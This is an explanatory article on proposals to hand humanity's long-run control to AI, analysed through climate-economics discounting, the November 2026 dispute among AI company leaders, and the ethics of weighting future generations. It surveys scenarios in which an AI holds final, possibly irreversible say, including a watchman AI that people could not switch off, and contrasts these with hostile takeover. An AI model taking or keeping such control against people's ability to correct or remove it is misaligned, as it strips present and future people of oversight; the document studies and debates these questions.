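# Discounting, future generations, and decisions to hand long-run control to AI

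## What it means to hand long-run control to AI

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a handover is a decision to give AI systems the final say over humanity's long-run direction. Supporters expect AI to reach superintelligence, meaning it would be far more capable than people at nearly everything, and they think a superintelligence with good aims would steer the world better than people can. Opponents want people to keep the power to choose and change their civilization's direction, even if people choose worse. The idea circulated for years among AI researchers in and around San Francisco. In November 2026 it reached the general press under the name "handoverism", and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, publicly rejected it.

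A government that cuts carbon emissions pays now so that people a century or more from now suffer less damage, and climate economists have argued for decades about how much weight that later damage deserves. Handing long-run control to AI reverses the timing. The gains come early, while the loss of control, if nobody can undo it, falls on every generation that follows. How much that loss matters therefore depends a good deal on how much weight one gives the distant future.

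### Handover, delegation, takeover and extinction

People already delegate a great deal to AI without giving up human control, which is the ability of people, now and later, to choose and change the direction of their civilization. For example, a programmer who lets an AI agent write code overnight can read the result in the morning and throw it away. A handover ends human control. Delegation becomes a handover when people can no longer take the power back, which requires both a recognized right to do so and the practical means. A constitution might let a parliament dismiss an AI administrator by simple majority, but that right would be of little use if nobody still understood the systems the administrator runs.

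Delegating work to AI can be hard to distinguish from handing it control. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a strategy in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. The reasoning is that refusing to defer becomes uncompetitive as AI improves, and that controlling the systems becomes infeasible once they are capable enough. The plan does not make AI sovereign, but it could still become a handover if, after a few generations of AI-designed successors, people kept the right to take decisions back but no longer had the means.

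A hostile takeover also ends human control, perhaps just as thoroughly, but in a takeover AI systems seize power against people's will, whereas in a handover people give it to them "gently, and by choice", as Parekh (2026) puts it in the newsletter essay *AI*. A few executives could in principle make that choice for eight billion people. Whether any generation may bind all later ones is a separate dispute about legitimacy.

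People could also lose control without deciding to hand it over. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The losses from a handover therefore include only the control that people would otherwise have kept.

Human extinction is a different outcome from a handover, though some people welcome both. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, cites the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who sees humanity as an intermediate step on the way to machines. Most supporters of a handover want people to survive. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. In the version Teslo describes, people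 become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization whose course they no longer decide. They may be healthy, long-lived and very rich, but it is hard to put a figure on their loss of control.

### Five proposals, and which ones people could undo

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out five forms of handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh places them on a slider that runs from human rule today through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels and Night Watchman to God.

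The first four names are allusions that suggest what each would involve. The army of twentieth-century Turkey saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. It removed several elected governments and afterwards let civilians govern again. A Kemalist AI would, by analogy, leave daily government to people and step in when they broke certain founding rules. President Claude, named for Anthropic's AI model, suggests an AI at the head of the executive. A Parliament of Angels would be an assembly of benevolent AIs that decide together, so no single system rules. Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and an AI in that role would presumably do the same.

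Teslo quotes Alexander for the fifth proposal. If people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, meaning it had the aims they wanted, Alexander would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. People could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo's impression is that Alexander favours this version.

How much an AI does is separate from how hard it is to remove. President Claude looks the easiest to undo, as long as the office keeps fixed terms and people can still enforce them. A Kemalist AI would interfere far less from day to day, but it could overrule elected governments, and it would be hard to dismiss because the attempt could count as a breach of the rules it guards. Voters could replace the Parliament of Angels at the next election if they choose its members, but not if the members choose their own successors. A night watchman has a narrow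 job, but if that job includes stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival AI, a watchman that people could switch off might fail at it, which may be why the watchman sits so far along the slider.

In the God scenario, people could regain control only if the AI chose to return it. A benevolent AI might well do so if asked, but it would still have the final say. Only this scenario is therefore a full handover, since a President Claude that people can remove is a large-scale form of delegation. People who argue about "handover" can easily have different scenarios in mind. Teslo also objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. This objection is strongest when the handover is irreversible, because people could discover a mistake and be unable to act on it.

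### The dispute of November 2026

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reports that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. The argument Mills describes is that once AI demonstrably cures diseases and prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical, much as people ought to drive less once self-driving cars prove safer.

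Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

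Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided faster, that would not justify giving up self-determination. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but often thinks it desirable to automate a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, because this will save lives. He would still slow or stop some automation, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

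Both accounts can be true, since Mills's sources described what some employees believe and Amodei spoke for himself. Most of the remarks Mills collected are about delegating tasks. One, from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, comes closer to government because it concerns who gets what, and deciding that is a large part of governing. Amodei suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values.

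Outside readers disagree about how to take the denial. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports one. Such figures need care, because people can expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that people who hold it do not always think it is good.

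Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

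No company leader in this exchange defended a full handover. They disagree about whether delegating task by task will add up to one. Mowshowitz argues that the companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He quotes an OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon and who says that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but organizations that give more of themselves over to AI succeed, so they converge on doing it. If roon is right, a company could sincerely oppose a handover and still help bring one about.

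### What people would gain and what they would give up

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *Humans Were Never in Control* (Hanania, 2026), says futurists expect AI to bring cures, protection from disasters, and an economy a hundred or even a thousand times larger. She adds that the same futurists describe a world with little for most people to look forward to. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 233 years to become a hundred times larger, so an AI boom that achieved this in 30 years would bring forward about two centuries of ordinary growth.

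Not all of these benefits should be credited to a handover. An AI that people can dismiss may also find a cure for cancer, and Amodei separates tasks like designing a drug from governing. The gain from a handover is only what people could not get by delegating tasks to such an AI. That might be speed, or protection against dangers that people are too slow or too divided to handle. Supporters think this gain is very large, but someone who thinks delegation would deliver nearly all the benefits has little reason to consider giving up control.

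A handover gives up human control, and most of the people who lose it are not the ones who decide. Those alive at the time get the early gains and live out their lives without control. Their descendants also inherit the wealth, but they never had the choice. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and people not yet born cannot be asked. Hanania objects in his title that if humans were never in control, there is little to lose. No single person steers history, but populations have voted out governments and abolished institutions that their grandparents thought permanent, and a handover would end this shared power of correction.

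### Present value

Economists compare a gain that comes soon with a loss that never ends by converting both into present value, the amount today that would be as good or as bad as the later sum. If savings earn 5% a year, someone who needs $105 next year can put aside $100 now, so $105 next year has a present value of $100. Each further year of delay divides the present value by 1.05 again. The 5% is the discount rate. At a discount rate of r, an amount X that arrives in t years has a present value of X/(1 + r)^t.

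Now let the loss be the same amount, L, every year for ever, starting one year from now. Its present value is

L/(1 + r) + L/(1 + r)² + L/(1 + r)³ + … = L/r.

A bank deposit of L/r that earns interest at rate r pays out L every year and never runs down, so having L/r today is as good as receiving L every year forever. A permanent loss of L a year is therefore equivalent to losing 20 years' worth of L today if r is 5%, or 100 years' worth if r is 1%.

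Most of that difference comes from the far future. At 5%, the first fifty years make up about 91% of the total, but at 1% they make up only 39%. A loss two hundred years away counts for about 1/17,000 of its size at 5% and about 1/7 at 1%.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a handover brings cures and growth thirty years sooner than people would get them otherwise, a gain of B a year for thirty years, but causes a loss of L a year forever. At a 5% discount rate, the gain is worth 15.4 times B and the loss 20 times L, so the handover is worthwhile if B is more than 1.3 times L. At 1%, the figures are 25.8 and 100, and B has to be almost four times L. The rate matters here because the loss outlasts the gain. If both were permanent, they would be worth B/r and L/r, and the handover would be worthwhile whenever B was larger than L, whatever the rate. The discount rate is therefore much less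 important to anyone who thinks that people could never reach the same prosperity by themselves.

### Discounting money and discounting welfare

So far L has been a sum of money, and there are good reasons to discount money even if we care just as much about later people. Money invested today grows, so a smaller sum now can pay for a larger one later. And if later people are richer, an extra $1,000 does less for them, just as it does less for a millionaire than for someone living on $10,000 a year.

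Neither reason carries over to welfare, which is how well people's lives go. Nobody can invest welfare and earn interest on it, and a year of severe pain in 2200 hurts as much as a year of the same pain in 2030. Discounting welfare means counting it for less only because it comes later. Economists call the yearly rate of this discounting pure time preference and write it δ. The consumption discount rate, r, covers all the reasons for discounting an extra unit of consumption, and a formula called the Ramsey rule connects the two rates. A person can discount money at 4% a year and welfare at zero without contradiction.

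If more wealth could make up for losing control after a handover, we can state the loss L in money and divide it by r. If living without a say makes life worse however rich people are, L is a constant yearly loss of welfare, and we divide it by δ instead. With δ at 0.1%, the total loss is 1,000 times the yearly loss. With δ at zero, the total is infinite unless something else would have ended human control anyway. The argument that what happens in three centuries hardly matters because markets discount at 5% therefore uses a discount rate for money to draw a conclusion about welfare.

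Whether a handover is a good trade then depends on three questions. The first is how much the welfare of later people counts. The second is whose values count, since people alive now would be deciding how much control matters on behalf of descendants who may value it more or less than they do, and who on some views include AI systems. The third is how valuable it is to wait, since a generation can hand over control later but cannot undo a permanent handover. Even if an offer is attractive, accepting it now has to be better than accepting the same offer in thirty years, when people would know more about the AI receiving the power.

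## How climate economists set a discount rate

Economists who have to choose between a discount rate of 1% and one of 5% usually start from the Ramsey rule. It goes back to a theory of saving that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the consumption discount rate, δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) is how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer.

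### Where the rule comes from

Suppose a society gives up £1 per person this year, invests it, and gets back £(1 + r) next year. The Ramsey rule gives the r at which this exchange leaves total welfare unchanged.

Economists usually assume that the value of an extra pound is proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption per person. With η at 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. With η at 2, it is worth a quarter as much. If consumption grows at rate g, next year's pound is therefore worth (1 + g)^(−η) times as much as this year's. Pure time preference then divides the value of next year's welfare by 1 + δ. The exchange breaks even when

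1 = (1 + r) × (1 + g)^(−η) / (1 + δ), or 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η.

When all the rates are small, the right-hand side is very close to 1 + δ + ηg, which gives the rule. With δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, r is 2.5%.

Economists call ηg the wealth effect. If growth stops, ηg is zero and the discount rate is just δ. If people expect their descendants to be poorer, g is negative, and an extra pound later can count for more than a pound now.

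η also expresses a view about inequality. Someone who sets it at 2 thinks a pound does four times as much good for a person on half the income, which is a strong reason to redistribute from rich to poor. But in a growing economy the people alive today are the poor ones. A strong dislike of inequality therefore leads to heavier discounting of later money, which surprises many people who meet the rule for the first time.

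### Stern and Nordhaus

The British government published the Stern Review, a 700-page study of the economics of climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern, in October 2006. Stern concluded that unchecked warming would be as bad as losing at least 5% of the world's output every year, forever, and that about 1% of output a year would pay for avoiding the worst of it. William Nordhaus of Yale, who had built one of the first models joining climate and economy, replied in 2007 that the case for such drastic early action depended on an unusually low discount rate. In terms of the Ramsey rule, they disagreed about every number:

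| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% |

Stern set δ at 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct, and he did not discount benefits just for coming later. Nordhaus's overall rate of 5.5% applies to the coming decades. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%, which follows from his δ and η if growth slows to 1.5%. At Stern's overall rate of 1.4%, $100 of climate damage a century from now has a present value of about $25, compared with $1.20 at 4.5% and 47 cents at 5.5%.

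Nordhaus showed how much the choice of δ and η affects policy by changing only those two values in his own model. With his values, the best carbon price for 2015 was about $35 per ton of carbon, or roughly $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. Stern's values raised it roughly tenfold, to about $360 per ton of carbon.

δ explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's, although accounts of the dispute often trace it to δ. The other 2.7 points come from ηg. How they divide between η and g depends on which one we change first, because the two are multiplied. Doubling η adds 1.3 points at Stern's growth rate and 2 points at Nordhaus's. If we average the results from the two orders, η accounts for about 40% of the whole gap, δ for about a third, and g for the rest.

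Nordhaus also ran a third version, which matters more for handovers than the other two. He kept δ at Stern's 0.1% but raised η until the model matched the returns investors earn. The carbon price fell almost to its original level. So someone who shares Stern's δ can still agree with Nordhaus about how to value future losses of money. They would disagree about a constant yearly loss of welfare, because its present value depends only on δ. That value is 67 times the yearly loss at Nordhaus's 1.5% and 1,000 times at Stern's 0.1%.

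### Choosing the numbers from ethics or from markets

Stern chose δ and η by asking how much later people ought to count and how much inequality matters, which economists call the prescriptive approach. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach, choosing values that reproduce observed interest rates and savings. The two approaches would give the same discount rate in an ideal economy, where people would save until the return on capital equalled δ + ηg, but in real economies the rates can differ by several percentage points.

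Critics of the prescriptive approach complain that a handful of economists put their own ethics in place of the preferences people show when they save. Nordhaus accused its users of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted Stern's δ but argued that the low η had absurd consequences. In a simple model with no technological progress, Stern's values imply that a society should save 97.5% of its income. According to a later reply, the figure falls to between 25% and 32% in a model closer to those Stern and Nordhaus used, so Dasgupta's objection depends heavily on the simpler model.

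The objection from opportunity cost is harder to answer. Money invested at 5% a year grows 131-fold in a century, while money put into a climate project that returns 1.4% a year grows only fourfold. Critics argue that if we care about people in 2126, we should invest the money where it grows fastest and let them spend it on sea walls. This works only if somebody makes the investment and every generation in between leaves it alone, which no institution can promise today.

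The main trouble with the descriptive approach is that market rates reflect bargains among living people, mostly about their own lifetimes, and people not yet born take no part. It is also unclear which market rate to use. Drupp and colleagues cite figures showing that since 1900 the global average return after inflation has been about 0.8% a year on short-term government bills and 1.8% on government bonds. Shares have earned much more, but part of that return compensates investors for bearing risk. Stern's 1.4% is close to the return on bonds, and his critics' rates are closer to what private firms pay for capital, so both camps can appeal to the market. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure than they admitted about which interest rate to use instead.

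Market rates can at most show how to discount the money involved in a handover to AI. Nobody trades the right to dismiss an AI government in 2150, so we can't use prices to estimate what that right is worth or how fast its value changes.

### What discounting experts recommend

In 2001 Weitzman reported a survey of more than 2,000 economists, whose preferred discount rates for climate policy ranged from −3% to 27%. He had not asked for their reasons, but Drupp and colleagues did in a 2014 survey. They wrote to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals and analysed responses from 197, of whom 185 gave numerical answers. Their questions concerned global averages over more than a hundred years.

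The median recommended rate was 2%. The medians for its parts were 0.5% for δ, 1 for η and 1.6% for growth. Individual recommendations ran from 0 to 10%, but more than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. They disagreed more about δ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% of the experts gave 0.1% or less, while a long tail of higher answers reached 8%.

Most experts also did not follow the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's own δ, η and g into the formula, the average result was about 3.5%, well above the average recommendation of 2.3%. One reason is uncertainty about growth, which gives people reason to save as a precaution. The extended Ramsey rule accounts for this by subtracting ½η(η + 1)σ² from the rate, where σ² is the variance of growth. Experts who raised uncertainty in their comments recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others.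 Those who raised the growing scarcity of nature recommended rates almost a full point lower, because they doubted that more consumption makes up for a poorer environment. One could similarly doubt that more consumption would make up for a loss of human control.

How much weight experts gave to justice rather than market returns made a larger difference than any of these factors. Experts who relied only on justice recommended, on average, a rate 2 percentage points lower than those who relied only on forecast returns. Few experts took either position, and the median expert gave justice 70% of the weight.

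Economists have no special training in justice, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written on discounting. Of the 46 they approached, 29 replied. The median rate was 2.4%, with δ at 0% and η at 1.3, and all but one of the philosophers who gave a range were comfortable with 2%. But only 15 gave numbers, and some questions got as few as ten answers, so a few different responses could change the medians. The written comments are better evidence, and in them many of the philosophers reject the practice of adding up welfare over time. The journal version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), warns that the agreement on 2% hides important ethical differences.

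One respondent, a philosopher, would set η at 1.5 for most effects on later people but at zero for wrongful harm to them, such as harm from climate change. The reasoning seems to be that wronging someone is no less serious because the victim is rich. Anyone who thinks that handing control to AI wrongs later generations by taking it away from them could say the same, and would then not discount the loss for their greater wealth, however large the AI boom.

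The agreement on a 2% discount rate also depends on ordinary economic growth. In 2014 the highest long-run growth forecast was 5% a year, and only 28 of the 181 experts who answered expected more than 2%. They were not asked what discount rate would suit an economy that grows a hundredfold in a few decades.

### Official rates in Britain and the United States

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, switched in 2003 from rates based on private returns to a version of the Ramsey rule. Until 2026 its manual for judging public projects, the Green Book, set δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic and similar risks. This gave a discount rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years, with lower rates after that because of uncertainty.

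Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, who had both worked on the expert surveys, reviewed the rate for the Treasury and recommended 3% in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (June 2026). They lowered assumed growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25, kept δ at 0.5% and subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare economic disasters. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and practice in other countries. They kept the extra 1%, but now to account for the risk that public projects bring the smallest benefits when the country is already doing badly. Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September 2026 that the Treasury had adopted the 3% headline rate.

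Freeman and Groom recommend a separate discount rate of 1.5% for projects that work as insurance, such as a pandemic preparedness programme. Such a programme yields little in most years and a great deal in the worst ones, when people are poorer and need the benefit more. Human control could qualify for this rate too, because the power to dismiss an AI government is worth most if that government turns out badly. Using 1.5% instead of 3% would double the present value of losing that control forever.

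American practice is more descriptive and has changed between administrations. From 2003 federal agencies used 3%, roughly what savers earned on safe assets, alongside 7%, an estimate of the pre-tax return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced both with a basic rate of 2% in November 2023. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke that revision and restore the 2003 guidance and its two rates. In May 2025 the budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a law requires it.

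Two governments greatly changed their estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide by changing the discount rate, without new information about the climate. Nesje and colleagues note that during Trump's first term, raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the official American estimate by a factor of seven. New York State lowered its rate from 3% to 2%, and its estimate rose from $40 to $125.

### What an AI boom would do to the rate

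Futurists who expect AI to make the economy a hundred times larger within, say, thirty years are expecting growth of 16.6% a year. With Freeman and Groom's δ and η, and leaving aside their adjustments for risk, the Ramsey rule gives these rates:

| Growth per person | Discount rate r | Present value of losing L a year forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.4% | 42 × L |
| 5% | 6.8% | 15 × L |
| 10% | 13% | 7.7 × L |
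| 16.6% | 21% | 4.7 × L |

The last column assumes that growth never ends, which is hard to believe at the higher rates. But even if growth stops, later money stays discounted for as long as people remain richer than they are today. If η is 1.25, an extra pound is worth only about 1/316 as much to someone a hundred times richer as it is to people today. A handover that cost later generations that rich a fixed sum each year would then be almost costless by this measure.

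Growth in the Ramsey rule means growth in consumption per person. If AI systems produced a hundred times as much as today but used most of it for their own projects, and people consumed only ten times as much, the weight on an extra pound would be about 1/18. Average consumption also hides how the gains are distributed. If they went mainly to the owners of AI companies, an extra pound could matter as much to everyone else as it does now.

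Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish reversed this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, first circulated in 2023. If investors expected AI either to make them far richer soon or to kill everyone, they would see less point in saving, and interest rates would have to rise to persuade them to lend. High long-term rates could therefore reflect either expectation, but low ones suggest that investors expect neither. Evidence from many countries showed that real interest rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. The three economists concluded that market interest rates did not reflect an expectation of transformative AI within the next few decades.

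Yields have risen since then but remain ordinary. Thirty-year inflation-protected British government bonds paid 2.2% a year in June 2026, according to Freeman and Groom. With their values for δ and η, that matches expected growth of roughly 1.4% to 1.8%, depending on whether one includes their allowance for disasters.

Bond yields in June 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general expectation of a boom, but they are consistent with investors giving one a modest probability. Suppose investors saw a 10% chance of a hundredfold boom within thirty years and otherwise expected growth of 1.5%. In a boom, the payoff from their bonds would add almost nothing to their welfare, but because this would happen in only one case out of ten, the thirty-year rate would rise by just a third of a percentage point. An even chance would add about 2.3 points. Investors can also be wrong, and those who do expect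 a boom may prefer buying shares in AI companies to betting against government bonds.

Current market rates reflect expectations of ordinary economic growth, so it is inconsistent to promise that a handover to AI will make the economy a hundred times larger and then discount the results at 2%. A higher rate that matched the promised growth would make later monetary losses count for less, which helps the case for a handover, but it would also reduce the present value of the extra wealth that supporters promise.

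### When the decision changes the path of growth

To derive the rule, we moved a single pound from one year to the next and took the economy's growth as given. That works for a railway or a hospital, which barely changes national income. Supporters of a handover expect it to change the growth rate itself, so we no longer know whether to value an extra pound as poorer people would if there were no handover, or as much richer people would if there were one.

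A made-up example shows how far apart the answers can be. Consumption per person is 1 today. In thirty years it will be 1.56 if people keep control and growth stays at 1.5%, or 100 if a handover brings a boom, a difference of 98.4. We use an η of 1.25 and leave δ aside. The gain in that year is 56 if we value each of those 98.4 units at what an extra unit is worth to people who have 1.56, but 0.3 if we use its worth to people who have 100. Both calculations apply the Ramsey rule correctly, each to a different one of the two paths.

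The correct gain is 2.3, the difference in welfare between the two paths. With η at 1.25, welfare from consumption is u(c) = −4c^(−0.25), which is −3.58 at the ordinary path's consumption of 1.56 and −1.26 at the boom path's 100. The first few extra units do people a lot of good and the last few do almost none, so no single value per unit is right for all of them. Discounting along the ordinary path therefore overstates the gain by a factor of about 24, and discounting along the boom path understates it by a factor of about seven.

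To judge a handover, then, one has to add up welfare year by year on each path,

u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + δ) + u(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …,

and include in each year's welfare whatever it is worth to people to control their own future. η now does more than set a rate. At any value above 1, welfare from consumption has a ceiling. In the example it can never rise above zero, and it stands at −4 today, so a hundredfold increase already supplies about two-thirds of everything that wealth could ever add. At an η of 1 or less there is no ceiling, and a big enough boom can outweigh any fixed loss.

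Stern's team simulated many possible futures with different amounts of growth and climate damage, calculated welfare along each, and expressed the result as a permanent percentage cut in consumption. The well-known 1.4% discount rate is an average that summarizes those paths. Treasury practice may also be moving toward direct analysis of welfare. Freeman and Groom recommend it instead of a standard discount rate for effects more than 125 years away and for the largest projects, partly because these projects "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself". They would treat irreversible outcomes, such as extinction or lock-in, as a question about keeping options open.

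Comparing whole paths removes r from the calculation but not δ. Whoever makes the comparison still has to decide how much a year of life in 2226 counts relative to a year of life now, and neither growth forecasts nor bond yields can settle that.

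## Should the welfare of later people count for less?

Most moral philosophers who have written about pure time preference think its rate, δ, should be zero. Henry Sidgwick (1907), a Victorian utilitarian, held that people's happiness is worth the same whenever they live. Frank Ramsey, whose rule economists still use, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Many critics of utilitarianism agree. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, points out that John Rawls, probably its best-known twentieth-century critic, also saw no grounds for discounting welfare over time. Nordhaus was therefore unfair to treat Stern's near-zero δ as a peculiarity of British utilitarians.

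The basic argument against giving later people's welfare less weight is that we need a reason, such as greater need, to help one person ahead of another. Being born later is not such a reason, since it does not make anyone's pain milder. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), asked readers to imagine learning at twenty-one that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At a δ of 1%, one life in Cleopatra's day would outweigh 700 million lives today.

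Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, also argued for counting later people equally. In later work he added that time preference makes the value of a life depend on when somebody judges it. At a δ of 1.5%, a woman living in 2126 gets less than a quarter of full weight in a decision made today but full weight in one made in 2126, though nothing about her has changed.

Sidgwick allowed one exception, because we are less sure how our acts will affect later people or whether they will exist at all. But this exception concerns uncertainty, not how much their welfare matters. The chance that nobody will be alive belongs in the extinction hazard h, as does Stern's 0.1%.

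Small differences in δ have large effects over centuries. The table shows how many lives at a later date would count as much as one life today.

| Years from now | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 145 | 1,710 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 21,000 | 2.9 million |

The philosopher Toby Ord notes that at a δ of 1%, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts as less bad than one year of the same damage now. If δ is 1.5% and every year is as good as this one, all welfare after the year 3026 counts for about as much as twelve minutes of welfare today. Anyone who wants to ignore the distant effects of a handover because of discounting needs a strong argument for a δ that large.

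### Would a zero rate demand too much?

Many economists think a zero rate would require absurd sacrifices from the present. Kenneth Arrow's *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) starts from an argument by Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose only one generation can make an investment that pays a small amount to every later generation forever. Each pound it gives up reduces its own welfare by a limited amount but adds an unlimited amount to the total welfare of later generations. If δ is zero, it should therefore keep giving until it has almost nothing left.

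No such investment exists, so Arrow also considers an economy in which every generation can invest at the same return, r. If people save a share s of their income, and saving is the only source of growth, the economy grows at g = s × r. With δ at zero, the Ramsey rule then gives

r = ηg = η × s × r, so s = 1/η.

Arrow cites estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which imply saving at least two-thirds of income. He calls this an unacceptable strain on the present generation and tentatively puts δ at about 1%.

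But a δ of 1% hardly solves the problem. With a positive δ, the same model gives s = (r − δ)/(η × r). If capital earns 5% and η is 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1% lowers the saving rate only from 67% to 53%, and lowering it to 20% would take a δ of 3.5%. The extreme result comes mostly from assuming that saving is the only source of growth. If growth comes from better technology, people only have to save enough for capital to keep pace with income, and the best saving rate at a δ of zero is capital's share of national income divided by η. With a capital share of one-third, that is 22%. If AI did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and the best saving rate would return to Arrow's two-thirds. But by then people might be rich enough to save that much comfortably.

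Even if a zero rate required too much, we could limit what any generation must give up without deciding that later people's welfare is worth less. A doctor may refuse to work every weekend without thinking that weekend patients matter less. Arrow comes close to this view at the end of the lecture. He argues that people have duties to themselves as well as to others, so each generation may give extra weight to its own welfare. Each generation would then give all very distant generations equal weight, whereas a constant δ gives each century less weight than the one before.

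Refusing a handover could also do living people great harm, since some might die of diseases that an AI in charge would have cured sooner. A limit on sacrifice might excuse them from accepting that loss, but Arrow's argument is about how much one generation must give to the next. It does not by itself show that a generation may protect itself by taking away something later people would otherwise have had.

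### Ranking futures that never end

Koopmans also made a more abstract argument about ranking all possible futures, where each future is an endless list of how well successive generations live. It seems reasonable to require that a tiny change in everyone's welfare never causes a sudden jump in the ranking, and that making one generation better off and nobody worse off always counts as an improvement. Koopmans showed that a ranking with both properties must favour earlier generations in at least some cases, and Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no such ranking can treat all generations equally. Adding up each generation's welfare fails even in simple cases. If every generation has a welfare of 1 in one future and 2 in another, the second future is plainly better, but both totals are infinite.

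One answer is to compare running totals of welfare. The better future is ahead after any number of years, so we can rank it higher without discounting. This method leaves some pairs of futures unranked, but that may be acceptable for the sake of equal treatment. Another answer is that the future may not be endless. If humanity faces even a small constant chance of extinction each year, the expected total is finite even when δ is zero.

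The proof also doesn't determine how large δ should be. A rate of one in a billion a year satisfies Koopmans's conditions as well as 1.5% does, and it gives a life a thousand years away almost full weight. Arrow reports that Koopmans still had an ethical preference for treating generations neutrally.

### What living people want

Another defence of a positive δ appeals to democracy. People prefer to have good things sooner, and perhaps a government should respect that preference even if philosophers object to it. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019), by Tyler Cowen, accepts part of this. If what matters is satisfying people's preferences, a person's impatience about their own life counts, even if it is no better justified than loyalty to a basketball team. But this reasoning doesn't carry over to different generations, because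 a generation that spends now and leaves its grandchildren to go without is sacrificing their comfort rather than its own.

It is also unclear how much living people want to discount later lives. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked people in about 3,000 American households to choose between a programme that would save lives now and one that would save more lives later, varying the delay and the number saved. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six in 25 years or about 45 in 100 years. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 7.4% over 25 years and 3.9% over 100 years.

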